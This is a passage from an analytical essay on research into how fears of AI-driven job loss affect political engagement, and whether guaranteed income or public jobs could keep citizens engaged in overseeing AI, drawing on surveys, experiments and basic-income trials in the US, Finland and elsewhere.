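Most of the evidence so far is not about AI but about things like late paychecks, cheap mortgages, Chinese imports and factory robots. A few recent studies asked people about AI itself, or had them read about it and measured the effect. These studies test most directly whether expecting AI to take jobs makes people more or less politically active, but their results seem at first to contradict each other.

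The most discouraging results come from *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026). In this paper, people see AI as labor-replacing if they think it removes more jobs than it creates, and as labor-creating if they think the opposite.

### A survey of 38 countries and two experiments

Granulo and colleagues first analyzed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who saw AI as replacing human labor were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers accounted for demographic differences, political views and attitudes to technology. The University of Vienna, where two of the researchers work, gives discussions, civic participation and helping to design technology policy as examples of such engagement.

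*AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (Tognetti, 2026) dates the survey answers to April and May 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The answers probably come from a European Commission survey with matching dates and almost the same number of respondents, described in ALLEA's *What Europeans think about science and technology*. Respondents were also only mildly pessimistic about jobs on average, with a mean answer of 3.16 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, according to ScienceBlog.

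In 2024, 66% of EU citizens still thought that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, according to Verian's *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*. Euronews' *Majority of people still afraid robots will 'steal' their jobs* (2025) puts the figure at 72% five years earlier, so the arrival of chatbots does not seem to have made Europeans more pessimistic.

The 2021 survey can't show whether beliefs about AI affect people's views of democracy, because the influence could run the other way. Someone who already thinks the system favors the rich may expect companies to use AI against workers. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran two framing experiments with representative samples of 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read about a future in which AI replaces human labor or one in which it creates new jobs. Those who read about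 replacement reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments.

ScienceBlog calls the effect "very large" but gives no number. By one common convention, that label means a gap of at least 1.2 standard deviations. With a gap that size, about 88% of the people who read about replacement would score above the other group's average for lost trust. A short text is unlikely to have changed people's actual trust in democracy that much. A very large effect is more plausible if participants were judging how much such a future would erode trust, as the phrase "erosion of trust" suggests. In that case, the experiments show how people expect job losses to affect democracy, which is weaker evidence about how they would behave.

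### Fear or hope?

The University of Vienna's account and LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) both describe only the two scenarios, with no mention of a neutral group that read nothing about jobs. Without such a group, a difference between the two groups could mean that fear discourages people, that hope encourages them, or both.

Suppose people who read nothing would rate their willingness to engage at 5 out of 10. The numbers in the following table are invented, and each row shows the same two-point gap between the groups.

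| What is really happening | Reads nothing | Reads that AI replaces jobs | Reads that AI creates jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear discourages people | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hope encourages people | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Both encourage people, but hope does so more | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Only the first row fits the claim that expecting job losses reduces engagement. In the last row, reading about job losses makes people more willing to engage than they were before, although the experiment seems to show the opposite.

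The text about job creation may account for much of the difference between the groups. Most people already expect AI to destroy jobs, so they learn little from a text about job losses, whereas one about job creation may surprise them. On the other hand, people often react more strongly to bad news than to good. The experiments can't show which text had the larger effect, and the University of Vienna says the research did not examine the psychological mechanism.

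Granulo thinks "targeted communication" could help by explaining that democratic choices can shape AI's effect on work. That is sensible advice, but his team's experiments didn't test it. They varied what would happen to jobs, not how much control citizens would have over the outcome.

### Three speeches and a petition

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that did include people who read no message. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 read nothing, and the rest read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

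The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches.

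Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The speeches changed those figures as follows.

| Change from reading nothing, in percentage points | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
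| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| Willing to sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 (could be chance) | −3.4 | −0.9 (could be chance) |
| Willing to sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 (could be chance) | +0.9 (could be chance) |

Battiston and colleagues write in their abstract that politicizing AI reduces political mobilization. Mobilization did fall by about 1.9 points on average across the three speeches, but they explain in the body of the paper that the whole drop comes from the optimistic and balanced speeches. The pessimistic speech made people more eager for government action and left their willingness to sign about the same. The margin of error for its effect on signing runs from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of about 3.3, so the speech is unlikely to have discouraged many people.

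This is evidence against the simplest reading of Granulo and colleagues' experiments, that the thought of job losses makes people give up on politics. But it does not support the mobilization model much better. If grievances easily turned into action, a speech that raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points should also have made more people willing to sign.

The two teams' results also conflict on how people respond to good news about AI. People who read that AI would create jobs were more willing to engage in Granulo and colleagues' experiments, but people who read the optimistic speech in this study were less willing to sign a petition. This may be because the studies asked different questions. Someone hopeful about AI may like the idea of helping to shape its future but see nothing to petition against. The optimistic speech mostly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, which fits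 that explanation. Each speech also ended with a politician promising to act, which may have reassured some readers that they didn't need to.

All three speeches included the claim that the response to AI would define the character of the reader's nation for generations, which is close to the message Granulo recommends. None of the speeches clearly increased willingness to sign, but because they all included this claim, the experiment can't isolate its effect.

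### Who responded to the pessimistic speech

The pessimistic speech did increase willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among those not in work, education or training. The second group must have consisted largely of retirees, because its 3,867 members far outnumbered the people who were unemployed or outside the job market. The speech therefore seems to have mobilized mainly people whom AI could not put out of work.

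These figures are tentative because Battiston and colleagues looked at more than a dozen subgroups, and some differences will arise by chance. Still, they fit with another finding, that none of the speeches significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology. Participants apparently reacted to what AI might do to the country rather than to them personally, a concern that retirees can share.

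Among workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, the pessimistic speech raised support for the pessimistic petition by 2.9 points but did not significantly change the share willing to sign any petition. So some of these workers chose a different petition, but the group did not become more active overall.

The other two speeches lowered willingness mainly in the United States, where each reduced it by 5.1 points. In Germany and Italy, the changes were smaller and could be due to chance. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries, so the larger drop in the United States may not reflect a real difference.

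Some of the most insecure people may have left the experiment before they could be measured. About 9% of participants quit when they reached the questions about the speech, and younger, poorer and less educated people were more likely to do so. Reweighting the sample to account for this made the main results slightly stronger. But this correction works only if the poor people who quit would have answered like those who stayed, which is doubtful if the ones who quit were the most tired or distracted.

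### From willingness to signatures

At the end of the survey, participants could click through to Change.org and sign the petition. Across all groups, almost 43% had said they would sign, but only 320 people, or about 3%, did. Roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would sign did so.

This partly reflects the study's design. The researchers wanted to offer the link as soon as people said they would sign, but the polling company did not allow it. Participants also had to leave the survey for another site and put their names to a public petition, though the researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that early signers would not worry about being identified. But signing an online petition is among the easiest political acts, so the gap between intention and action is probably wider for filing regulatory complaints and attending planning hearings.

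The people who did sign were more moderate than those who only said they would. The balanced petition got 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. Nobody can tell which speech the signers had read, because Change.org's records could not be matched to the survey. The experiment therefore shows how the speeches affected what people said they would do, but not whether they affected real signatures.

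An increase in demand for intervention might produce little action. Out of every 1,000 participants, roughly 640 wanted politicians to intervene without prompting, and about 28 signed a petition. If the pessimistic speech persuaded another 67 people to want intervention, and they signed at the same rate, the petitions would gain about three signatures.

When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the speeches no longer had any detectable effect on what policies people wanted. By then, Trump had won the US presidential election and the German government had collapsed, which may have led people to forget a made-up speech. About half said they had become politically active on AI or would in future, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. About a quarter had looked up a political leader's position on the subject.

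### More interest in unions, less in voting

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) tested something closer to a threat to one's own job than a general speech about the economy. In the spring of 2022, they asked 4,284 American workers and job seekers aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was about 35%.

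Half of the participants then learned the average estimate that people in similar occupations had given in an earlier survey, while the other half received no information. A cook who had put her risk at 10% and read that others put it at 47% got bad news, and one who had put it at 80% got good news. Golin and Rauh could separate the effects of bad news and good news by comparing each group with people who received no information.

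People who got very bad news, a figure at least 50 points above their own, became 9.3 points more likely to say they would join or stay in a union. Milder bad news raised that intention by 2.8 points, and good news had no effect. Bad news did not make people more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. As the mobilization model predicts, workers turned to collective protection when they felt threatened.

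Voting intentions moved the other way. For every 100 points by which the figure exceeded someone's own estimate, the share planning not to vote in the next presidential election rose by 5.1 points. Most gaps were much smaller, and a worker who learned that her risk was 20 points higher than she thought would be only about one point more likely to plan not to vote. Good news had a roughly equal and opposite effect, but the effect was not statistically significant for any single category of good or bad news, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

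Golin and Rauh also found that good news slightly raised trust in politicians, while bad news had no effect on it. This somewhat supports the idea that hope produced part of the gap in trust that Granulo and colleagues found. However, trust in politicians is narrower than trust in democracy, and bad news had more effect than good news on many other outcomes, including preferred taxes.

The experiment suggests that "engagement" is too broad a word, because the same information made people keener on unions and, if anything, less keen on elections. A worker might reasonably conclude that a union can negotiate over her job next year but a president probably won't. If many workers reason this way, insecurity could shift scrutiny of AI from elected bodies to workplaces, which would help only those with a realistic chance of joining a union.

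### What people think AI will do to the economy

People's reactions to AI also depend on how they think it affects businesses and consumers. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Participants watched a short video about ChatGPT, read about a company adopting such a tool, and predicted how this would affect its profits, sales, product quality, prices, workers' skills, pay inequality, wages and hiring. The researchers then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers.

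| Belief about AI | Share of people |
|---|---|
| It replaces workers' skills, lowers wages and quality, and benefits only companies | 37.5% |
| It makes workers better at their jobs and improves products | 33.5% |
| Don't know | 17% |
| It makes little difference | 12% |

Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular policies in every group. But people who thought AI replaces workers were more likely to choose taxing and regulating AI than people who thought it helps workers, who preferred education and retraining. Those who thought AI replaces workers were also more likely to choose cutting immigration, especially of low-skilled workers, which has nothing to do with AI.

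The beliefs were also correlated with past votes. Americans who thought AI replaces workers were more likely to have voted for Trump in 2020 than those who thought it helps workers, while Canadians who thought it replaces workers leaned toward the left-wing New Democratic Party. Opinions about ChatGPT can't have caused votes in 2020, two years before it came out. Party loyalty, or its underlying causes, may therefore influence what people believe about AI, and politicians in different countries could use the same belief for different political ends.

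People who answered "don't know" were more often older women with little education and low incomes. The resource model would predict that such people find it harder to scrutinize AI, whatever happens to their jobs. The study reports correlations, so none of this shows that insecurity causes policy preferences or beliefs about AI. Public opinion is also still forming. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that answers about AI's effects vary with respondents' age and how the questions are framed.

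### When people want strict rules at work

Sacchi and Buzzelli surveyed 24,493 people in 11 countries about when AI at work should face strict regulation. Demand for strict regulation was highest when AI eliminated jobs without increasing company profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

Respondents did not want the strictest rules when profits rose, which suggests that their main motive was not resentment of companies getting rich from layoffs. Perhaps they saw job losses as a harm that only some wider benefit could justify. They may also have hoped that profitable companies would hire more people later or pay more tax.

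Left-leaning people wanted stricter rules than right-leaning people, but AI's effect on jobs changed preferences across the political spectrum, as much among radical-right voters as among others. Radical-right parties, which mostly favor AI, might change their position if enough of their voters cared about the issue.

Trying to strengthen oversight by telling people that AI will create jobs could make them more willing to take part but give them less reason to ask for constraints. In Granulo and colleagues' experiments, people who read about job creation were more willing to engage than people who read about job losses. But Sacchi and Buzzelli's respondents wanted looser rules when they considered a case in which AI created jobs.

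### Workers who expect to gain

Some of the workers AI could affect most do not feel threatened by it. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses surveys and experiments in Western Europe to argue that people in occupations highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to make them more productive, and so improve their pay and job prospects. For example, a lawyer who can draft a contract in half the time may hope to handle twice as many clients.

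Such workers have less reason to want a bigger safety net. In the study, people in more exposed occupations supported redistribution, the left and the populist right less, and the mainstream right more. Anelli and colleagues found almost the reverse for industrial robots, which increased support for the radical right.

It also seems to clash with Knotz's finding that educated workers who felt vulnerable to technology leaned toward populist or radical-right parties. But Knotz asked people whether they expected technology to replace them, whereas exposure depends on the tasks in their occupation. Two accountants can be equally exposed even if one expects a raise and the other a layoff, and researchers who measure only exposure will average their responses together.

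If most exposed workers are hopeful, they don't feel insecure, so insecurity won't weaken their scrutiny of AI. They also won't form the angry constituency that the mobilization model depends on. But less support for redistribution doesn't necessarily mean less support for AI oversight. A lawyer may oppose higher taxes and still want courts to be able to examine an AI system that misleads her clients.

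This optimism may not last. Edlich and Slok found that real wage growth in the United States had slowed in occupations with heavy AI use, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found less hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. High earners aren't always confident about their jobs. Among the top tenth of earners in Golin and Rauh's survey, people under 40 put their chance of losing their jobs to automation at nearly 50%, while older people put it below 30%.

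Seeing AI do their own job may change workers' minds faster than reading about it. Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment by Massimo Anelli and others, in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The video affected their support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. So a threat to people's own work may influence their views on AI rules without changing their views on welfare.

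### Wanting rules, trusting democracy and acting

The studies conflict less when their outcomes are considered separately. The prospect of job losses fairly consistently increases people's desire for somebody to impose rules on AI. It may reduce their trust in elected governments to act in people's interests, though that evidence lacks a neutral comparison. Its effect on whether people spend time, money or effort to bring about rules depends on what they can do.

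A person can support AI regulation but be unlikely to act on that view. For example, a translator who wants strict limits on AI but thinks her government will always side with technology companies would count as a supporter of regulation in a poll, but she may never write to her representative. A retired engineer who is only mildly worried but trusts his government might readily sign a petition. If AI makes more people like the translator, polls will show growing support for oversight while fewer people attend public hearings.

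But distrust can also drive people to act, especially those with a strong sense of political efficacy, the belief that they can influence politics. None of the AI experiments shows how the prospect of job losses affects this belief, although differences in it might explain why some frightened people organize and others don't.

Whether people engage also depends on their opportunities to act. Battiston and colleagues found little about AI in political leaders' Facebook posts and the main parties' programs in the three countries they studied. They warn that voters who want action and find no party offering it could become apathetic. Their survey took place in 2024, when voters had no obvious way to act on their worries. By the 2026 midterms, American candidates were campaigning heavily against data centers, which gave voters a way to act, though these campaigns addressed electricity bills more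 than jobs.

### What a few minutes of reading can show

All the experiments use brief texts to simulate economic insecurity that may last years. Reading a text can change what people expect, but it doesn't drain their savings, take up their free time or separate them from their coworkers. The experiments therefore test the effects of thinking about job loss and leave out most of the ways hardship seems to have reduced political activity in Marienthal or among Schaub's interviewees.

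Some texts hardly change people's expectations either, so experiments that use them can't show how insecurity affects people. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a US experiment from March 2024 in which some participants read that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, while others read 2030 or 2060. Those who read 2026 were not significantly more alarmed, and one of the researchers, Anil Menon, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

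Real insecurity could have larger effects than these texts because it is constant. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one alarming article lowers someone's willingness to engage by 1 point, and that half of the effect disappears every month. With one such article a month, the total drop just after each article approaches

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points.

If someone reads four articles a month, about 84% of the effect remains from one article to the next, and the total drop approaches 1/(1 − 0.84), or roughly 6 points. An effect too short-lived to appear in a follow-up survey could therefore still build up in someone who reads about layoffs every week. But people also get used to bad news, so the tenth article might have much less effect than the first.

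The direction of the effect could also change over time. A worker who fears for her job for two years may join a campaign or give up on politics, but an experiment in which participants read alone for a few minutes can't capture either response. Studies of people who have lived with insecurity are therefore a better guide to its long-term effects, though few of them concern AI.

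## Would an income floor keep citizens engaged?

If hardship drives people out of politics, a guaranteed income should bring some of them back. Researchers have tested this in two large randomized experiments, and the results seem to disagree. In the United States, a nonprofit gave people on low incomes a lot of money, but they did not become more politically active. In Finland, the government gave unemployed people little or no extra money but attached fewer conditions to their payments, and more of them seem to have voted.

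Neither experiment measured scrutiny of AI, though worries about AI led to the American one. Its research director, Elizabeth Rhodes, says in Onello's *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?* that Sam Altman originally wanted to find ways to soften the loss of jobs to AI.

### A thousand dollars a month

The American experiment recruited about 3,000 people in Illinois and Texas. The research plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, limited participation to people aged 21 to 40 with a household income of no more than three times the federal poverty line. It excluded people in subsidized housing or on certain disability benefits, who could have lost that help by taking part. Recruiters offered "$50 or more" a month, so nobody joined expecting a large sum. The researchers picked 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The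 other 2,000 received $50 a month, partly to keep them answering surveys.

Average household income was just under $30,000, so an extra $12,000 a year was a large increase. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients' labor market participation fell by 4.1 percentage points and their other income by about $1,800 a year. They were still roughly $9,600 a year better off than the comparison group ($12,000 − $600 − $1,800). Since they had more money and more free time, the resource model predicts that they would become more politically active.

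Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found no effect of extra income on political participation or engagement. Official records showed no change in voter registration or turnout. David Broockman, a political scientist, told the podcast host Chris Hayes that the effect on turnout was a "pretty precise zero". In surveys, recipients knew no more about politics and followed the news no more closely than the comparison group.

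Broockman and colleagues can rule out an effect on turnout as large as the usual link between income and voting would predict. If people with $10,000 more a year are normally 5 points more likely to vote, ruling out a 5-point effect would mean that at least part of this gap comes from something other than current income, such as education or upbringing. Smaller effects are harder to rule out. If turnout is around 50%, a simple comparison of 1,000 people with 2,000 others has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. Adjusting for past voting can narrow that margin, but an effect of about one point would still be hard to distinguish from zero.

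The money also didn't change trust in government, political polarization or support for democracy. Broockman (2025) reports no effect on authoritarianism either. This counts against the hope that cash would make people less receptive to authoritarian leaders. Losing an income could still make them more receptive, because people may react more strongly to losing a job than to receiving a gift.

Recipients did rate their own and other racial groups about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale, and they thought a little better of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the study, suggests that people in a better mood view everyone more favorably. This may not be good for oversight, because governors could gain support from prosperity they did nothing to create.

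The researchers also interviewed 156 participants about every six months. Those who avoided politics mentioned its divisiveness, their own disillusionment and a lack of mental bandwidth. Recipients and the comparison group gave similar explanations, which suggests that money worries were not the main demand on their attention. One recipient became more politically active, but this was because a friend she met while volunteering at a health clinic took her to political events.

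Schaub's finding that going a few days without money lowers turnout could still be right. The payments arrived on the third Wednesday of each month, so the 2022 midterms fell 20 days after one payment and eight days before the next. Some recipients may have been short of money again by then. But if payments raise turnout only when they arrive in the week of an election, an income floor does little to keep people engaged for the rest of the year.

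### Fewer conditions in Finland

In January 2017, the Finnish government replaced the unemployment benefits of 2,000 randomly chosen people with an unconditional payment of €560 a month for two years. The recipients had been getting about the same amount after tax, so mainly the rules changed. Other unemployed people could lose their benefits if they failed to apply for jobs or meet other goals in an employment plan, and their benefits stopped when they found work. The 2,000 recipients kept the payment whether or not they met such goals or found work. The law made participation compulsory, so the results don't depend on who volunteered.

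Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, used official records to see who voted in the local elections of April 2017, about four months after the payments began. Turnout was 36% in the comparison group and 2.9 points higher among recipients. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to 6 points, so the result could be due to chance. Electronic voting records covered only 655 of the 2,000 recipients, so the difference amounts to about 19 extra voters.

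The evidence is stronger for people who vote only sometimes. Hirvonen and colleagues used age, education and other characteristics to predict how likely each person was to vote, then looked for effects in three groups.

| Predicted likelihood of voting | Effect in 2017 local elections | Effect in 2019 national election |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −1.1 points (could be chance) | −4.2 points (could be chance) |
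| Middle half | +6.5 points | +4.9 points |
| Highest quarter | −1.0 points (could be chance) | −1.0 points (could be chance) |

With a different method of predicting turnout, the estimated 2017 effect on the middle group was 8.4 points. The researchers had expected the effect to be in this group, since habitual voters would have voted anyway and people who rarely vote are hard to persuade. The effect seems to have outlasted the payments, which ended four months before the 2019 election. But the 2019 figures in the table imply an average effect of only about 1 point across all recipients. By the 2021 local elections, the effect on the middle group had shrunk to 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

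Extra money does not seem to explain the rise. Recipients who found a job received the €560 on top of their wages, while those who stayed unemployed had about as much as before. Yet turnout rose by 5.4 points among people who were unemployed for more than nine months of 2017, with no sign of a rise among those who worked that long. The numbers are too small to be sure that the two groups differed.

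Recipients also seemed to trust the political system more. In a telephone survey near the end of the experiment, their trust in parliament was 0.17 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's, and their sense that they could influence social issues was 0.23 higher. They also reported less stress. But only 28% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, and people pleased with the payments may have been more willing to respond. When Hirvonen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the people surveyed and those in the official records, only trust in parliament and politicians was still clearly higher among occasional voters.

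The change in turnout is puzzling because recipients' dealings with officials changed so little. In the first year, 65% still drew up an employment plan, compared with 70% of the comparison group, and they spent an average of 97 days in job programs, compared with 110. Many also claimed other benefits that came with the old job-search rules. If removing conditions did raise turnout, knowing that nobody could take the money away may have mattered more than having fewer forms to fill in. The government had also written to tell recipients that they were in an experiment, and the letter may have made some of them feel noticed.

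The policy was an extremely expensive way to get people to vote. A 2.9-point rise among 2,000 people is 58 votes in one election, and the experiment's net cost was €5.5 million, or nearly €95,000 per extra vote. Nobody would adopt a basic income for its effect on turnout alone, but the government had other goals, including less bureaucracy and more employment.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in almost every way that might matter.

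| | United States | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Nonprofits | The national government |
| Who took part | Volunteers aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | Unemployed people aged 25 to 58, by law |
| Extra income | About $9,600 a year | Little or none for people who stayed unemployed |
| Conditions on existing benefits | Unchanged | Relaxed |
| Turnout | No detectable effect | Up 2.9 points (could be chance) |
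| Trust in politics | Unchanged | Higher, in a survey few people answered |

Broockman thinks the source of the money matters. The American recipients knew that it did not come from the government, so they had no new reason to care who governed. As evidence, Broockman points to an Oregon lottery for public health insurance, which raised turnout, and to similar findings about the dividend from Alaska's oil fund. That dividend has ranged from about $300 to $2,000 a year, far less than the $12,000 that had no effect in the American experiment. Mortgage relief, which raised turnout among US homeowners, also fits this explanation because it came partly through a federal program.

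Votes for a party followed the same pattern during the New Deal. The Works Progress Administration employed people directly, while the Public Works Administration paid private companies to hire them. Broockman describes research by Brian Hamel which found that only the direct jobs, which workers could easily trace to the government, increased support for the Democrats, the party behind the New Deal. This could both help and hurt oversight, because people who know whom to thank may become more active but less critical.

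The conditions on benefits may also matter. If better treatment by officials raises turnout but extra money doesn't, that would explain both results. The Americans got more money and dealt with the same welfare offices, while most of the Finns got no extra money but a more secure claim to their benefits. The two explanations are hard to separate, because only a government can relax the conditions on its own benefits.

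Differences between the participants may also have contributed. All the Finns were claiming benefits under official supervision, whereas many of the Americans had jobs, and the research plan excluded some of the people who depend most on welfare agencies. Finland also registers voters automatically, welfare carries little stigma there, and all its major parties supported the experiment. In the United States, recipients might have to register before voting, and a federal version of the payment would probably divide the parties.

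The results may also differ less than they appear to. If the true effect were about 1 point in both countries, neither experiment could reliably detect it, and by chance one could easily show no effect while the other showed 3 points. The Finnish result for occasional voters makes chance a less convincing explanation, but that result is based on a few hundred recipients.

### How officials treat people

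Older research supports the idea that people learn about politics from their dealings with welfare offices. Hirvonen and colleagues cite Joe Soss, who studied Americans on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash program with strict supervision. Recipients had one part of political efficacy, confidence in their own ability, and were proud of having learned to handle a difficult system. But they lacked the other part, confidence that anyone would respond. They came away believing that government did not listen to people like them, and they voted less.

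Lawrence Mead and other defenders of supervision argue instead that requiring people to look for work helps integrate them into society and politics. The Finnish results count somewhat against this, since turnout did not fall when the requirements were relaxed and recipients kept looking for work about as hard as everyone else.

If treatment matters more than money, governments could get some of the benefit cheaply by ending threats of sanctions against claimants or explaining decisions properly, without paying people who already have jobs. They could also do damage by automating welfare badly. A mother who loses her benefits because of a computer's decision and can't find anyone to explain it may conclude that complaining about AI is pointless.

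But more trust does not always improve oversight, because someone who trusts parliament completely may see no need to check what it does about AI. Scrutiny depends on people believing that a complaint will get a fair hearing, which is different from believing that politicians usually get things right. The Finnish survey used trust in politicians to measure whether people felt heard, so it can't separate these two beliefs.

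### Casino money and Cherokee children

Payments may affect children more than their parents. When the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in western North Carolina, the tribe shared part of the profits among its members, at first about $4,000 a year for each adult. Non-Native families nearby received nothing. In *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) used this difference to study how the money affected voting among parents and their children.

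The parents voted no more than before, which fits the American experiment, where more money also had no effect on adults. But the payments made children from the poorest families more likely to vote when they grew up, which narrowed the gap in turnout between people from poorer and richer homes. This effect on children helps explain why people with higher incomes vote more, even if giving an adult money does not make her vote. Other studies of the same payments found that children stayed in school longer, had better mental health and got on better with their parents, any of which could make them more likely to vote later.

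An income floor might therefore strengthen democracy, but slowly. A child who is eight when the payments begin can't vote for ten years. If governments write the most important rules for AI in the next few years, they will do it before these children can take part.

The comparison has limits. The money came from a tribe, and members may have seen it as their share of common property rather than as welfare. The casino also brought jobs and visitors to the area. Akee and colleagues could compare families before and after the payments began, but they could not observe what would have happened without the casino.

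### Newer pilots

American cities and charities have since run many smaller programs. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* counts over 250, probably because it includes other kinds of cash programs.

Evaluations of these pilots have mostly covered work, health and household finances. Mureithi (2026), in *Can political leadership help move guaranteed income from temporary pilots*, reports that 300 low-income Atlanta residents who received $500 a month were more than twice as likely as a comparison group to be able to afford an unexpected $400 expense. Employment did not change. Across 30 randomized pilots that reported on employment, Corinth and Mayhew found that the share of people with jobs rose by an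 average of 0.8 percentage points. In the larger American experiment, recipients worked less, perhaps because each received $36,000 in total, about three times the average in the pilots.

Better protection against a surprise bill should reduce acute financial hardship, which Schaub linked to lower turnout. But a program with 300 recipients is far too small to show whether it raises turnout. Researchers would need roughly 4,000 people in each of two equal groups to have a good chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point change.

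*UBI was already justified* (2026), an opinion piece from the Basic Income Earth Network, describes an "AI Dividend" in which two nonprofits pay $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 people who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. The initial $300,000 would cover 25 people. Even a much larger version could reveal little about universal payments, because it would include only people harmed by AI.

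Politics also limits what American cities can try. Mureithi reports that Texas, Iowa and Arkansas have restricted local programs. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, helped set up Atlanta's program when she was mayor. She could protect similar programs, but Republicans still control the state senate.

### Contributors and claimants

Some critics think an income floor would harm democracy even if it ended poverty. The economist David Autor argues that democracy needs citizens to be contributors, not only claimants. His objection resembles the argument about lost bargaining power, since people who only receive money have nothing to withhold from those who provide it.

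The experiments provide evidence against a cruder version of this objection, that cash makes people stop wanting to contribute. American recipients worked slightly less, but they seemed to value work more. They became less likely to agree that people shouldn't have to work, and there were signs that they became more supportive of work requirements in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. They may have wanted to show the interviewers that they wouldn't misuse the money. Many also said they wanted to cover their expenses through their own work, and they ranked affordable health care, education and housing above cash.

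Autor's objection is harder to test because it concerns a society where people can't contribute through paid work even if they want to. In *On the UBI Paper*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the American experiment provides little evidence about such a society. The recipients could still find jobs, and most of their neighbors had them.

Defenders of a floor reply that paid work is only one way to contribute. A woman who looks after her father or runs a tenants' association contributes a great deal without pay, and a floor could give her time to do more. BIEN argues that people would use the security to care for others and take risks. The American experiment gives only weak support for this, at least in politics, because recipients had more free time but did not spend noticeably more of it on public life. Retirees, however, do little paid work and are still among the most politically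 active citizens.

### Jobs instead of payments

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, wants the government to create work instead. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he argues that even if AI reduces the demand for labor, there are millions of useful jobs that nobody pays for. He calls them "double dignity jobs" because they give dignity to both the worker and the person she helps. For example, eight million American students attend schools without a counselor, and between 8 and 16 million people with disabilities such as autism or cerebral palsy depend on about 1.5 million trained support workers.

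Sperling also wants a floor of decent wages, health care and paid leave for anyone who works or contributes in some other way, and more help for workers and towns that AI hits hardest. He follows Franklin Roosevelt, who preferred public jobs to unconditional payments partly because he thought Americans would support help that came with work. Sperling calls this a "compact of contribution".

He also objects to the cost of universal basic income. Proposals of about $1,000 a month for each adult cost more than $3 trillion a year. He calculates that for about $1 trillion less, the government could fund 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, pay working families $10,000 for child care, and provide wage bonuses and either wage insurance or training for 50 million people.

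The comparison makes a basic income look more expensive than it is. If a well-paid lawyer receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax, the payment adds $12,000 to the official cost but doesn't change her income after tax. BIEN wants to recover money from high earners in this way, so that nobody has to prove need before getting help. A government would still have to raise the taxes, and Sperling's question about what else it could do with the money remains a good one.

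Jobs have some advantages over cash for oversight. The villagers of Marienthal lost much of their public life when they lost their workplace, and a new workplace could restore some of it. Sperling's school counselors and care workers would also see how AI systems treat vulnerable people, and they could form unions to complain about any problems. Receiving a payment would not put someone in a position to notice those problems.

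But public jobs create dependence too. A school counselor who criticizes an AI system the government favors may fear losing her contract, while a universal payment would continue whatever she said. People may also stop preferring human carers and teachers as AI improves. Some of these jobs could then feel like a pretense, which would defeat their purpose.

### Depending on whoever pays

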